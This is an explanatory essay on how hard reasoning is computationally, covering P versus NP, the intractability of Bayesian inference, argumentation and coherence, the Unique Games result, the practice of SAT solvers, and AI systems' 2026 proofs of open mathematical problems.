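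Theorists can fall back on a weaker hypothesis, such as the one Bill Gasarch suggests in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. He proposes that, for some c between 0 and 1, no method solves 3-SAT with n propositions in about 2 to the power nᶜ steps. If c were a half, 10,000 propositions could still require about 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

### How strong is the case for P ≠ NP now?

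Such a widely held belief turned out to be wrong, which is a reason to look again at P ≠ NP. Gasarch published notes he had written about two years earlier on why he believed several conjectures, including this one. For each, he listed the many people who had tried and failed to find a faster method. Three of the conjectures were then disproved in October 2026. One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Another was that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes about n² steps, but Anthropic found a method that takes about n to the power 1.9992. The long failure of human researchers to find a faster method is evidently weaker evidence that none exists than it once seemed.

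Gasarch had another reason to believe P ≠ NP, which he found more compelling. By the Cook–Levin theorem, a polynomial method for SAT would give one for every problem in NP. He regretted that nothing similar supported the other conjectures. This reason still rests partly on failed attempts, but they were made by people in many fields who were working on schedules, routes and circuits, often without SAT in mind. Also, the methods that refuted the other conjectures were only slightly faster than the conjectures allowed, while a polynomial method for SAT would have to be a far larger improvement.

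Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that he lowered his probability that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the October results, then raised it to 96% in November.

He raised it because of a proof about a related question, which Leslie Valiant had posed in the 1970s. In a square table of numbers with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Both extend to larger tables. If the rows are people, the columns are jobs, and each entry is 1 if the person can do the job and 0 if not, the permanent counts the ways to give each person a different job they can do. A polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute the determinant. Valiant conjectured that no polynomial number is enough for the permanent, which theorists write as VP ≠ VNP.

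Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of the conjecture on 23 November 2026. Anthropic's proof gives the stronger lower bound. If the bound's unstated constant were 1, computing the permanent of an n by n table would take at least n² operations when n is 256 and at least n³ when n is about 134 million. The exponent keeps rising without limit as n grows. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations.

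This proof does not settle P versus NP. Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that circuits that can only add and multiply could be much weaker than ordinary computers. An ordinary program can also inspect a number's digits and choose its next step accordingly. A proof that P ≠ NP would have to rule out every polynomial-time program of that sort, and Fortnow sees nothing in the new proof that could do so.

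P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote that he expected no proof, by human or machine, in his lifetime. A reader replied on Computational Complexity that AI might soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, in which case Fortnow's confidence implied that human mathematicians would fail for centuries. That autumn's results give the reply some force. Aaronson would not guess whether a proof was a day or a year away.

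### Gödel's letter

In March 1956, fifteen years before Cook's theorem, Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann about what a fast method would mean. He imagined a machine that receives a first-order formula and a number n, and decides whether the formula has a proof of length n. He asked how quickly the number of steps must grow with n on the best possible machine. If it grew only like n, or even n², he thought a machine could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, even though first-order logic is undecidable. Mathematicians would only have to choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, further thought would be pointless.

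Gödel's question is closely tied to P versus NP, because a polynomial method can check a proof of length n. If P equals NP, a polynomial method can also decide whether such a proof exists, and can find it. The method tests whether any proof begins with the first symbol of the alphabet, then the second, and so on until one does. It fixes that symbol and moves on to the next place. For a proof of 10,000 symbols in an alphabet of 100, this takes at most a million tests. The same procedure would find a way for the householder's beliefs to be true together, by fixing the truth or falsity of one proposition at a time.

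A machine that could determine whether a formula has a proof of up to n symbols would still not decide undecidable questions. When it finds that there is no such proof, a longer one may still exist. No program can calculate, for every formula, how large n must be to guarantee that a proof will appear if there is one. If a program could, searching up to that length would decide first-order logic, which Church and Turing proved impossible.

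What Gödel hoped for also requires a fast algorithm. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use. A method that took n¹⁰⁰ steps would be polynomial but slower than a truth table until n was nearly 1,000. A fast method would let a reasoner test large collections of simple beliefs for conflicts and find any short proof that existed. The reasoner would still need to supply the premises, and the method would not show whether they were true.

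A proof that P ≠ NP would establish that SAT is intractable, meaning that no polynomial method can always tell whether simple beliefs are consistent. But we might still know little about how many beliefs it takes for the difficulty to appear. For example, n raised to the power log n outgrows every polynomial, yet with logarithms to base 2 it is only about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ for 138 propositions. A computer performing a billion steps a second would finish that many in 19 days. The theorem would also concern the worst case, and Fortnow points out that it could hold even if existing programs for SAT worked well on the formulas people actually need to solve.

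## Is it easier to settle for probabilities or approximations?

A householder can weigh the arguments, become about 70% sure that a bath is leaking and call a plumber without proving it. But accepting an uncertain or slightly wrong answer doesn't necessarily make reasoning easier than searching for proofs and contradictions. Calculating exact probabilities is at least as hard as testing simple beliefs for consistency, and approximating probabilities with guaranteed accuracy is often just as hard.

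Suppose that before looking at the ceiling, the householder gives the bath a 20% chance of leaking and the roof a 10% chance, independently. The stain grows if and only if at least one of them leaks. The chance of a growing stain is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. If the stain does grow, the chance that the bath leaks rises to 0.2 ÷ 0.28, or about 71%. If the householder then finds a leak in the roof, the chance that the bath leaks falls back to 20%, because the roof already accounts for the stain.

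To do this for any evidence that might turn up, the householder needs a probability for every combination of true and false. Thirty yes-or-no claims have 2³⁰ combinations. The probabilities add up to 1, so the last one follows from the others, which leaves 1,073,741,823 to specify.

A *Bayesian network* shrinks this by recording only direct influences. It is a diagram with arrows to each claim from the claims that directly influence it, called its parents. The network gives a probability for each claim under every combination of its parents' truth and falsity. Multiplying the relevant probabilities gives the probability of any combination of true and false across all the claims. If no claim has more than three parents, 30 claims need at most 30 × 8, or 240, numbers. This reduction depends on an assumption of independence. Once the householder knows whether a claim's parents are true, earlier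 claims in the network must not change its probability.

A short description does not make the calculation short. The obvious method for finding the chance that the bath leaks, given that the stain grows, requires adding up the probabilities of every combination in which both are true. There are 268,435,456 of these, because each of the other 28 claims can be true or false.

### Exact probabilities

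In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that calculating probabilities in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. A network can encode a SAT formula. Each letter has a probability of one half, and each clause has a claim that is true exactly when the clause is true. A chain of more claims joins the clauses with "and", one at a time, so that no claim has more than three parents. The last claim in the chain has a probability above zero exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Only one of the eight assignments satisfies "(B or R) and (not-B or S) and not-S", so the last claim for that formula has a probability of 1/8.

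Multiplying that probability by the total number of assignments gives the number that satisfy the formula, so an exact calculation counts the solutions as well as showing whether there are any. Theorists call the class of such counting problems *#P* (pronounced "sharp P"). Dan Roth showed in 1996 that Bayesian inference is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in the class. In *Explaining Necessary Truths*, Kardeş and DeDeo (2025) describe Bayesian reasoning as counting the ways in which contingencies interact.

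Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. For example, 2-SAT is in P, but counting the solutions of a 2-SAT formula is #P-hard. A householder could therefore have beliefs that are easy to check for conflicts, while the probabilities based on them are intractable to compute.

### Approximate probabilities

An estimate can be within a fixed margin of the truth, such as five percentage points, or within a fixed ratio, such as a factor of two. The difference matters most for small probabilities. An estimate of 1% for a one-in-a-million event is within five points of the truth but too high by a factor of 10,000.

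Without evidence, it is easy to guarantee an estimate within a fixed margin of the true probability. A computer works through the network from parents to children, setting each claim to true or false at random with the stated probability, and counts how often the claim of interest comes out true. By a standard statistical bound, 738 runs give an estimate within five percentage points with at least 95% confidence, however many claims the network contains. But any method that guaranteed an estimate within a fixed ratio, such as a factor of two, could also solve SAT. The estimate would have to be zero if the true probability is zero and positive otherwise, so checking whether it is zero would settle whether the encoded formula is satisfiable.

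Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that estimating a probability given evidence is also NP-hard, for any fixed margin of error below 50 percentage points. A fast method for doing this could be used to solve SAT. We would take the network for a SAT formula, treat "the formula is true" as evidence, and estimate the probability that the first letter is true. If the estimate is at least 50%, the real probability is above zero, so some solution makes the letter true. If the estimate is lower, the real probability is below 100%, so some solution makes the letter false. We would fix the letter accordingly and repeat with the next one. If the formula has a solution, this procedure finds one, and if it has none, checking the final assignment shows that it doesn't satisfy the formula.

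| Probability to estimate | Error allowed | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Without evidence | a fixed margin | easy, by random sampling |
| Without evidence | a fixed ratio | NP-hard |
| Given evidence | a fixed margin below 50 points | NP-hard |
| Given evidence | a fixed ratio | NP-hard |

Unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee a smaller fixed margin of error in every case than always answering "50%", which is never wrong by more than 50 points. Random sampling can be slow because it has to discard every run that contradicts the evidence. If the evidence is a formula with 30 true-or-false variables and one solution, only about one run in a billion is kept. Dagum and Luby's result also covers randomized methods, assuming that such methods cannot solve every problem in NP quickly.

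### Choosing an action without an exact probability

The householder may need only a decision about whom to call, not a probability. Liu (2026) studied such decisions in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*. The decision-maker has a fixed list of actions and possible states of the world, and receives a signal such as a test result. They know the process that produces the signal, but are not given a table of how likely each signal is in each state.

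Liu proved that always choosing the best action is intractable unless one action is best in every state. The proof relies on the assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm can always tell whether most assignments make a formula true, which is weaker than assuming P ≠ NP. The best action can change when the probabilities cross a boundary, and the probabilities after a signal may be arbitrarily close to that boundary.

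Accepting a nearly optimal action does not help if the guarantee has to hold after every signal. Suppose calling the right specialist is worth 10, calling the wrong one is worth 2, and calling a general builder is worth 6 whatever the cause. Always calling the builder guarantees 60% of the best expected payoff. By Liu's theorem, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee 61% for every signal-producing process, even if each process has only two possible signals.

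The proof encodes SAT formulas in the process. For example, a signal might be possible only when the bath leaks and some assignment satisfies a particular formula. Interpreting the signal then requires determining whether the formula is satisfiable. The theorem therefore limits methods that must handle every process. Damp meters do not work this way, so the householder's own decision may be easy.

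Liu also considered guarantees that hold only on average or with high probability. Under other standard assumptions, these are still intractable in general. But if the number of possible signals is known to grow only polynomially, the decision-maker can come within any fixed percentage of the best average payoff by simulating the process many times and recording which states produced each signal.

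### Which restrictions make Bayesian reasoning feasible?

Many psychologists model perception and reasoning as Bayesian inference. When critics objected that the calculations were intractable, some modellers replied that the brain only approximates them. *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, 2011) argues that approximating the models' calculations is intractable too.

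A brain could still run a fast sampling algorithm. But on some inputs the algorithm's answers would be far from the Bayesian ones, so the Bayesian model would not describe what the brain was doing. A modeller can avoid this problem by restricting the inputs and showing that the calculation is feasible for the rest. The restriction then becomes part of the theory, and psychologists can test whether the situations people face satisfy it.

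The best-understood restriction is on the network's shape. Two claims are linked if one is a parent of the other, or if both are parents of the same claim. A covering puts the claims into overlapping groups so that any two linked claims share a group. The groups must be arranged in a tree, and those containing any given claim must form a connected part of it. The *treewidth* is one less than the size of the largest group, in the covering that makes that size as small as possible. A chain of 30 claims has treewidth 1, because 29 neighbouring pairs cover it.

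The standard method makes a table for each group and passes totals from one group to the next. For yes-or-no claims and treewidth w, the largest table has 2ʷ⁺¹ entries. The chain needs 29 tables of four entries each, or 116 entries in all. For a fixed treewidth, the work grows only in proportion to the number of claims.

Tables can be very large even when each claim has few direct influences. If 10,000 claims form a 100-by-100 grid, each has at most four neighbours, but the treewidth is at least 100 and the largest table has at least 2¹⁰¹ entries. *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (2012) shows that large random networks stop having bounded treewidth while they still have few links. People's beliefs are not random networks, so their treewidth has to be studied separately.

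*The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) argued that low treewidth is necessary as well as sufficient for efficient inference. The paper translated constraint satisfaction problems into Bayesian networks of almost the same treewidth, then applied a theorem that assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That hypothesis is widely believed but unproven, so the conclusion is conditional on it. Kwisthout (2015) relied on the same hypothesis to extend the argument to finding the most probable explanation of some evidence.

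Another argument, from Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha's *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (2012), still holds. They concluded that for any sequence of network shapes with ever-increasing treewidth, the time needed for exact inference grows faster than any polynomial in the treewidth, even with yes-or-no claims. Their main proof assumed that removing or merging some links and claims can reduce any network of large treewidth to a fairly large grid. Chekuri and Chuzhoy (2013) proved that assumption in *Polynomial Bounds for the Grid-Minor Theorem*. The proof still assumes that NP-hard problems stay intractable even for someone who can use a different method for each input size, which is somewhat stronger than assuming P ≠ NP.

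This result still allows treewidth to grow slowly. If treewidth grows only logarithmically with the number of claims, the tables grow polynomially. The result also concerns only the network's shape, but its probabilities can matter too. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, found that sampling with a fixed margin of error is feasible if the probabilities are not too extreme relative to the evidence. Limiting the number of parents does not make it feasible.

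Finding the most probable explanation becomes feasible if the treewidth is small, each variable has few possible values, and the best explanation is itself very probable. Without such restrictions, it is unclear even what counts as a good approximation. Kwisthout, in *Treewidth and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations*, distinguishes approximation by value, where the explanation is almost as probable as the best one, from approximation by structure, where it agrees with the best one on most claims. If "only the bath leaks" has a probability of 41% and "only the roof leaks" has 40%, the roof is an excellent approximation by value, but it would lead the householder to call the wrong specialist.

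### Weighing arguments without numbers

People judge arguments by asking which objections have answers, and rarely by assigning probabilities. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a model of this, the *argumentation framework*, which consists of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. The model leaves out the content of the arguments.

Suppose argument A is that the stain lies under the bath, so the bath is leaking. Argument B, that the stain grew in a week when nobody used the bath, attacks A. Argument C, that a guest used the bath that week, attacks B. A and C form an *admissible* set because they do not attack each other and, between them, they attack every argument that attacks either one. A alone is not admissible because it does not attack B.

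A maximal admissible set is a defensible position that would become indefensible if any other argument were added. Suppose a framework consists of 20 independent disputes, each between two arguments that attack each other. A maximal position takes one side in every dispute, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, of them. That number alone does not make the framework hard to evaluate, because it is obvious that every argument belongs to some maximal position and none belongs to all of them.

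The difficulty comes from connecting the disputes. To encode a SAT formula, we can let each pair contain an argument for a proposition and an argument against it. Each clause becomes an objection to a final conclusion, and the arguments that would make the clause true attack that objection. A position defends the conclusion only if it answers every objection, which means choosing sides that make every clause true. The conclusion is therefore defensible exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

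An argument is *credulously* accepted if it belongs to at least one acceptable position, and *sceptically* accepted if it belongs to all of them. *Complexity in Finitary Argumentation* (Andrews and San Mauro, 2025) lists the known results for finite frameworks. Credulous acceptance is NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP) for admissible sets. The same holds for maximal admissible sets, since any admissible set can be extended to a maximal one. For *stable* sets, which attack every argument outside themselves, credulous acceptance is NP-complete and sceptical acceptance is coNP-complete, the equivalent for coNP.

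Sceptical acceptance, which requires an argument to belong to every maximal admissible set, appears to be harder still to decide, as Paul Dunne and Trevor Bench-Capon showed in 2002. A counterexample is a maximal admissible set that leaves the argument out. Even checking one is difficult, because it requires confirming that no larger admissible set contains it.

A cautious reasoner can work faster by accepting every argument that nobody attacks, rejecting whatever those arguments attack, and repeating this with the arguments that remain. In the example of the guest, the reasoner accepts C, rejects B and then accepts A. This method takes polynomial time, but in the 20 disputes every argument has an attacker, so the householder would remain undecided about everything.

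The framework also takes the arguments as given. Andrews and San Mauro note that a rich language allows infinitely many to be built from a finite set of beliefs. In infinite frameworks generally, a computation may never produce any useful evidence for accepting or rejecting an argument. A search can do better if each argument has finitely many attackers and a program can list them. The conditions for an admissible defence can then be written as an infinite list of SAT clauses. If the clauses cannot all be true together, some finite part of the list is already contradictory. A search will therefore eventually expose an indefensible argument, but it may never end if the argument is defensible.

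### Looking for the best explanation

Another way to weigh arguments is *abduction*, or reasoning to the best explanation. Tom Bylander and colleagues analysed it in 1991 as a search for the most plausible set of hypotheses that together explain all the observations.

Suppose the householder has noticed a stain, a damp smell and a high water bill. A cracked pipe would explain all three. A leaking roof would explain the stain and the smell, and a running toilet would explain the bill. If the hypotheses do not interfere with each other, finding *an* explanation is easy. The householder can start with all of them and discard any that the others make unnecessary. But a householder who discards the pipe first ends up with the roof and the toilet, although the pipe alone would have been enough.

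Bylander and colleagues proved that finding the most plausible explanation is NP-hard in general. If some hypotheses are incompatible, or cancel each other's effects, even deciding whether any explanation exists is NP-hard. Abduction is hard because the value of accepting one hypothesis depends on which others the reasoner accepts, and argumentation is hard for much the same reason.

Philosophers who doubt that beliefs rest on foundations often say that a reasoner should choose the most coherent set of beliefs. Paul Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt formalized this idea in 1998. In their account, a reasoner has to accept or reject each proposition in a set. A positive constraint between two propositions is satisfied if the reasoner accepts both or rejects both, and a negative constraint is satisfied if the reasoner accepts one and rejects the other. Each constraint has a weight, and the most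 coherent choice is the one whose satisfied constraints have the greatest total weight.

If three propositions all have negative constraints between them, no choice can satisfy more than two of the three constraints. With more propositions, finding the best choice is NP-hard. Thagard and Verbeurgt proved this using *Max-Cut*, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Max-Cut is the special case of coherence in which every constraint is negative and has the same weight.

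Coherence allows a useful approximation, unlike a probability given evidence. Accepting or rejecting each proposition by tossing a coin satisfies half the total weight of the constraints on average. In the mid-1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a method for Max-Cut that does much better. It represents each point as an arrow in a space of many dimensions and turns linked arrows away from each other as far as it can. A random plane through the centre then divides the arrows into two groups.

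Two arrows at an angle θ add (1 − cos θ)/2 to the total that the computer maximises, and the plane separates them with probability θ/180°. The ratio of this probability to the amount added is lowest near 134 degrees, where it is about 0.744/0.847, or 0.878. Since the maximised total is at least as large as the value of the best possible division, the method achieves at least 87.8% of that value on average. Thagard and Verbeurgt adapted the method to coherence with the same guarantee.

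### What the Unique Games theorem settles

For three decades nobody knew whether a fast method could guarantee more than 87.8% for Max-Cut. Johan Håstad had proved that guaranteeing more than 16/17, or about 94%, is NP-hard, but that left the range between the two figures unresolved. In the 2000s, Subhash Khot and colleagues showed that if Khot's 2002 *Unique Games Conjecture* is true, guaranteeing more than 87.8% is also NP-hard.

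In a unique game, each variable takes a value from a fixed list, and each constraint links two variables so that the value of either determines the value of the other. If some choice of values satisfies every constraint, it is easy to find one by trying each value for one variable and following the constraints from there. The unique games conjecture concerns games in which a few constraints must fail. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced to Beat* (2026) describes it, roughly, as the claim that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even for someone willing to accept a poor approximation.

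OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026, along with a computer-checked version. According to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the proof translates 3-SAT into unique games in polynomial time. It is therefore NP-hard, for example, to distinguish games in which at least 99% of the constraints can hold together from games in which at most 1% can. So a reasoner who allows for a few mistaken constraints may face a much harder problem than one who can assume they are all correct.

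OpenAI also released a separate proof that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above the Goemans–Williamson value is NP-hard for Max-Cut. Since Max-Cut is a special case of coherence, the same limit applies to coherence, and the method that Thagard and Verbeurgt adapted has the best guarantee possible in polynomial time unless P equals NP. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz as saying that the release includes direct proofs of the best possible guarantees for all constraint satisfaction problems. The theorem adds little about Bayesian inference, because Dagum and Luby had already shown that guaranteeing an answer within any useful fixed margin is NP-hard.

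The collection also settles how well a fast method can repair conflicting beliefs. Suppose the householder knows which pairs of beliefs conflict and wants to resolve every conflict by giving up as few beliefs as possible. This is the *Vertex Cover* problem. A crude method picks any unresolved conflict, gives up both beliefs, and repeats until no conflicts remain. Every solution has to give up at least one belief from each pair picked, so the crude method gives up at most twice as many as necessary. Guaranteeing any fixed factor below two, even 1.99, is NP-hard.

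## Why are many hard problems solved in practice?

SAT is intractable unless P equals NP, yet engineers solve large SAT formulas every day. Chip designers, for example, use programs called SAT solvers to check that a circuit can never reach a forbidden state. Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026) report in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* that such formulas often have millions of letters and clauses.

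Many hard problems are solved in practice, which is a serious objection to any argument from complexity. A worst-case theorem shows that every fast method fails on some formulas, but not how common those formulas are or whether anyone needs to solve them. Malik and Zhang (2009) point out that formulas from practical problems aren't designed to be hard for solvers, and that solvers exploit this. If a householder's beliefs are more like practical formulas, such as those describing circuits, than like worst cases, checking them may be fairly easy.

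### How a solver learns from contradictions

Most solvers for industrial formulas use *conflict-driven clause learning* (CDCL), which João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced in 1996. Suppose the householder has four beliefs about the leak, where O stands for "the leak is old".

| Belief | Clause |
|---|---|
| The bath or the roof leaks. | B or R |
| If the bath leaks, it drips every day. | not-B or D |
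| If the bath leaks, the water lands on the plaster. | not-B or P |
| An old leak dripping on the plaster every day would have brought the ceiling down, and the ceiling is still up. | not-O or not-D or not-P |

The solver starts by guessing that O is true. Nothing follows yet, because the last clause leaves a choice between not-D and not-P. It then guesses R, and again nothing follows. When it guesses B, the second clause forces D to be true and the third forces P, a step that programmers call *unit propagation*. But O, D and P together make the last clause false, so the solver has reached a conflict.

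The solver then traces the conflict back to its causes. B forced both D and P, so O and B cannot both be true, and the solver adds a new clause, "not-O or not-B". The guess about the roof did not contribute to the conflict, so the solver jumps back past it to the first guess. With O still true, the new clause makes B false, and the first clause then makes R true. The solver guesses that D is true, the last clause makes P false, and every clause is satisfied.

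The new clause follows from the original ones, so adding it loses no solutions. It rules out 8 of the 32 assignments here, or a quarter of them. In a formula with 1,000 letters, a clause of the same length would rule out 2⁹⁹⁸ assignments.

Jumping back also saves work. If a solver could only reverse its latest guess and had made 20 irrelevant guesses between O and B, it might meet the same conflict under all 2²⁰ combinations of those guesses. On some formulas, plain backtracking takes exponentially longer than clause learning. *An Exponential Separation between Deterministic CDCL and DPLL Solvers* (2026) is about this difference.

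The solver chooses its next guess by a heuristic, such as preferring letters that appeared in recent conflicts. A bad choice can make the search very slow, but it can't make the answer wrong, because the solver stops only when it has satisfied every clause or reached a contradiction that doesn't depend on any guess.

### How far solvers get

SAT solvers compete every year on a fresh set of formulas. In 2025 the SAT Competition's main track used 400 formulas, including 62 that the organisers had not classified as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. For 2026, SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* limited sequential solvers to 5,000 seconds per formula and required a certificate for every answer. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) reports the winners' results.

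| Track in 2026 | Processor cores | Time limit per formula | Formulas solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 1 | 5,000 seconds | 276 |
| Parallel | 32 | 1,000 seconds | 300 |
| Cloud | 800 | 200 seconds | 301 |

The parallel winner could use 6.4 times as much processor time on each formula as the sequential winner, and it solved 24 more formulas. In the cloud track, the same program could use five times as much processor time as in the parallel track, and it solved one more formula than it had there. The comparison is rough because large groups of processors are harder to use efficiently, but it suggests that extra computing soon stops helping much.

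SAT Competition scores don't measure what share of practical problems solvers can handle. The 2026 rules required each main-track team to submit 20 new formulas. At least ten had to be formulas that MiniSat, an older solver, couldn't solve in a minute but the team's own solver could solve within an hour.

How solving time grows with problem size is more informative. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, tested a solver on 766 families of circuit-checking problems. Each family had 100 formulas, covering 1 to 100 steps of a circuit's operation. Solving time grew linearly with the number of steps in 333 families, polynomially but faster than linearly in 268, and exponentially in 148. The other 17 fitted no clear pattern. These labels come from curves fitted over a limited range, with some of the solver's usual simplifications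 turned off. Even so, only about a fifth of the families showed the exponential growth that worst-case theory leads us to fear.

### The peak of difficulty

Random formulas can be much harder to solve than industrial ones. To make a random 3-SAT formula, a researcher picks three variables at random for each clause and tosses a coin to decide whether to negate each one. In the early 1990s, researchers found that the difficulty of these formulas depends on the number of clauses per variable.

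Solvers quickly find a solution when a formula has few clauses per letter, because almost every such formula is satisfiable. With many clauses per letter, almost no formula is satisfiable, and wrong guesses soon lead to a conflict. Large formulas change from almost always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable at about 4.27 clauses per letter, and solvers take longest near that point. A wrong guess there may not cause a conflict until the solver has made many more guesses.

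A simple calculation shows why formulas stop having solutions as clauses are added. Each clause rules out an eighth of the assignments, so a formula with n letters and m clauses has 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ solutions on average. For 100 letters, the average is about 5 trillion with 300 clauses and 0.00002 with 600. It falls to 1 at about 5.19 clauses per letter. Most formulas stop having solutions before that point, because a few formulas with enormous numbers of solutions raise the average.

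A solver that handles industrial formulas with millions of letters can fail on a random formula near the peak with several hundred. But Singh and colleagues report that the difficulty of industrial formulas has little to do with the ratio of clauses to letters.

### A proof covering 10²³⁵⁵ possibilities

Solvers have also answered questions in pure mathematics. One was whether all the whole numbers can be split into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825.

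There are 2⁷⁸²⁵, or about 10²³⁵⁵, ways to divide 7,825 numbers into two groups. The team gave each number a variable, true for one group and false for the other, and wrote two clauses for each triple to keep its three numbers from all being in the same group. A number that belongs to only one triple can always be put in the opposite group from one of the other two, so that triple can be dropped. Repeating this step left 3,745 variables and 14,672 clauses. One program split the problem into a million cases and a CDCL solver helped to finish them, using 800 processor cores for about two days. The full proof takes up almost 200 terabytes.

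The team relied heavily on heuristics to choose where to split. They estimated that the job would take 300,000 processor-hours with the program's default settings. Tuning the settings by hand reduced this to about 35,000.

The computer's long search established that in every valid division of the numbers up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 are in one group, and 625 and 7,800 are in the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can't go in either group.

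The proof rules out all 10²³⁵⁵ divisions, although the computers examined only a tiny fraction of them individually. A reasoner can therefore sometimes be certain about all the possibilities without evaluating each one.

### When one feature of the problem is small

Worst-case theory usually measures difficulty by the size of the input, n, alone. *Parameterised complexity*, which Rod Downey and Michael Fellows developed in the 1990s, also uses a second number, k, that measures some feature of the input. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* if some method solves it in at most f(k) × nᶜ steps, where c is a constant and f can grow arbitrarily fast. If k is small, the problem may be easy even when n is huge.

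Vertex Cover, the problem of resolving conflicts between pairs of beliefs by giving some up, is an example. Suppose the householder has 100,000 beliefs and is willing to give up at most ten. There are about 3 × 10⁴³ sets of ten to try. Instead of trying them all, the householder can pick any conflict and consider giving up each of its two beliefs in turn, since at least one must be given up. Repeating this up to ten times produces at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, branches, each of which requires some scanning of the list of conflicts.

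Treewidth gives a similar result for SAT, but it doesn't explain why CDCL works. Many industrial formulas are easy despite having large treewidth. In the circuit-checking families, treewidth stays bounded as the number of steps grows, so a table-based method would scale linearly on all of them, but Zhang and colleagues point out that CDCL does not.

Singh and colleagues propose a different feature, which they call a *proofdoor*. For example, beliefs about each floor of a block of flats might connect to beliefs about the next floor only through the pipes between them. A solver could work through the top floor, keep a summary of what it implies about the pipes, and then move down. When the beliefs conflict, there is a short proof of the conflict if the summaries are short and each step is simple enough, and an idealised solver can find that proof in polynomial time.

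Zhang and colleagues found that a real solver usually produced short summaries on the families that scaled linearly, but not on those that scaled exponentially. When they scrambled some of the easy formulas, which doesn't change whether a formula is satisfiable, the solver guessed in a worse order, needed longer summaries and took more time. Industrial formulas are therefore easy partly because of how engineers happen to write them.

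A solver's method also matters. Counting is enough to show that eleven guests can't each have their own room in a ten-room hotel. When the problem is written as a SAT formula, an ordinary CDCL solver combines clauses instead of counting, so the problem gets exponentially harder for it as the number of rooms grows.

No general test identifies easy problems in advance. Singh and colleagues proved that no program can always determine whether a family of formulas has proofs of polynomial length.

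### No free lunch

According to the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, no search heuristic works better than the others on average over all possible problems. Suppose the householder can check three places for a leak, and all eight patterns of leaking and dry places are equally likely. Whichever place the householder checks first, four of the eight patterns have a leak there. Two more have their first leak in the second place checked, one has it in the third, and one has no leak. Every order of checking therefore does equally well on average, even if the householder uses the results of earlier checks to choose the next place.

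The general theorem covers any finite set of options and possible scores. All search methods that never check an option twice do equally well after the same number of checks, on average across every way of assigning scores to options.

This average weights every assignment of scores equally, so the scores a searcher has already seen carry no information about the rest. In real problems, what the searcher has seen does carry information about what remains. For example, a stain under the bath makes a leaking bath more likely, and a dry roof may make a dry loft more likely.

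Almost all the problems in the average also have no pattern that can be described briefly. For 30 letters, there are 2 to the power 2³⁰ ways to choose which assignments count as solutions. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰¹ of these can be expressed by a formula of at most 10,000 bits. The problems that people write down are therefore a tiny and unusual selection.

A problem's structure helps only if the heuristic suits it. Checking the roof first is a poor rule on a street where most leaks come from baths. The theorem also applies only to methods that learn about a problem by testing options one at a time. A SAT solver reads the clauses, so it can rule out many assignments without testing any of them.

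### AI searches for proofs

Looking for a mathematical proof also means searching through a vast number of possibilities. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof showed that a fluid that starts out moving smoothly, under smooth forces, can develop a point where its speed becomes infinite. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and another model took 17 more hours to put it into a form that a computer could check. The agents exchanged almost 5 million messages, and the computing cost several million dollars.

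The agents could not have done this by enumeration. If each had tested a billion strings of symbols a second for 88 hours, together they would have tested about 3 × 10¹⁸ strings. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, that is enough to cover every string of nine symbols but not every string of ten.

The agents also had a promising place to start. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already shown how to combine infinitely many smooth flows into one that reaches infinite speed, but their method needed forces that were not smooth. The agents still had to make the forces smooth. OpenAI also had some guidance in choosing the problem, because it began work after hearing rumours that two other researchers had solved a Millennium Prize problem.

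In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) reports that OpenAI's October release contained solutions to 372 open problems, although its AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given. Aaronson notes that Anthropic proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in November. Some of these problems may have been easier than mathematicians thought. According to Scientific American, an AI proof of a well-known conjecture about networks mostly combined methods people had already tried. Experts may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, and this sensible rule for saving effort can leave an accessible proof undiscovered.

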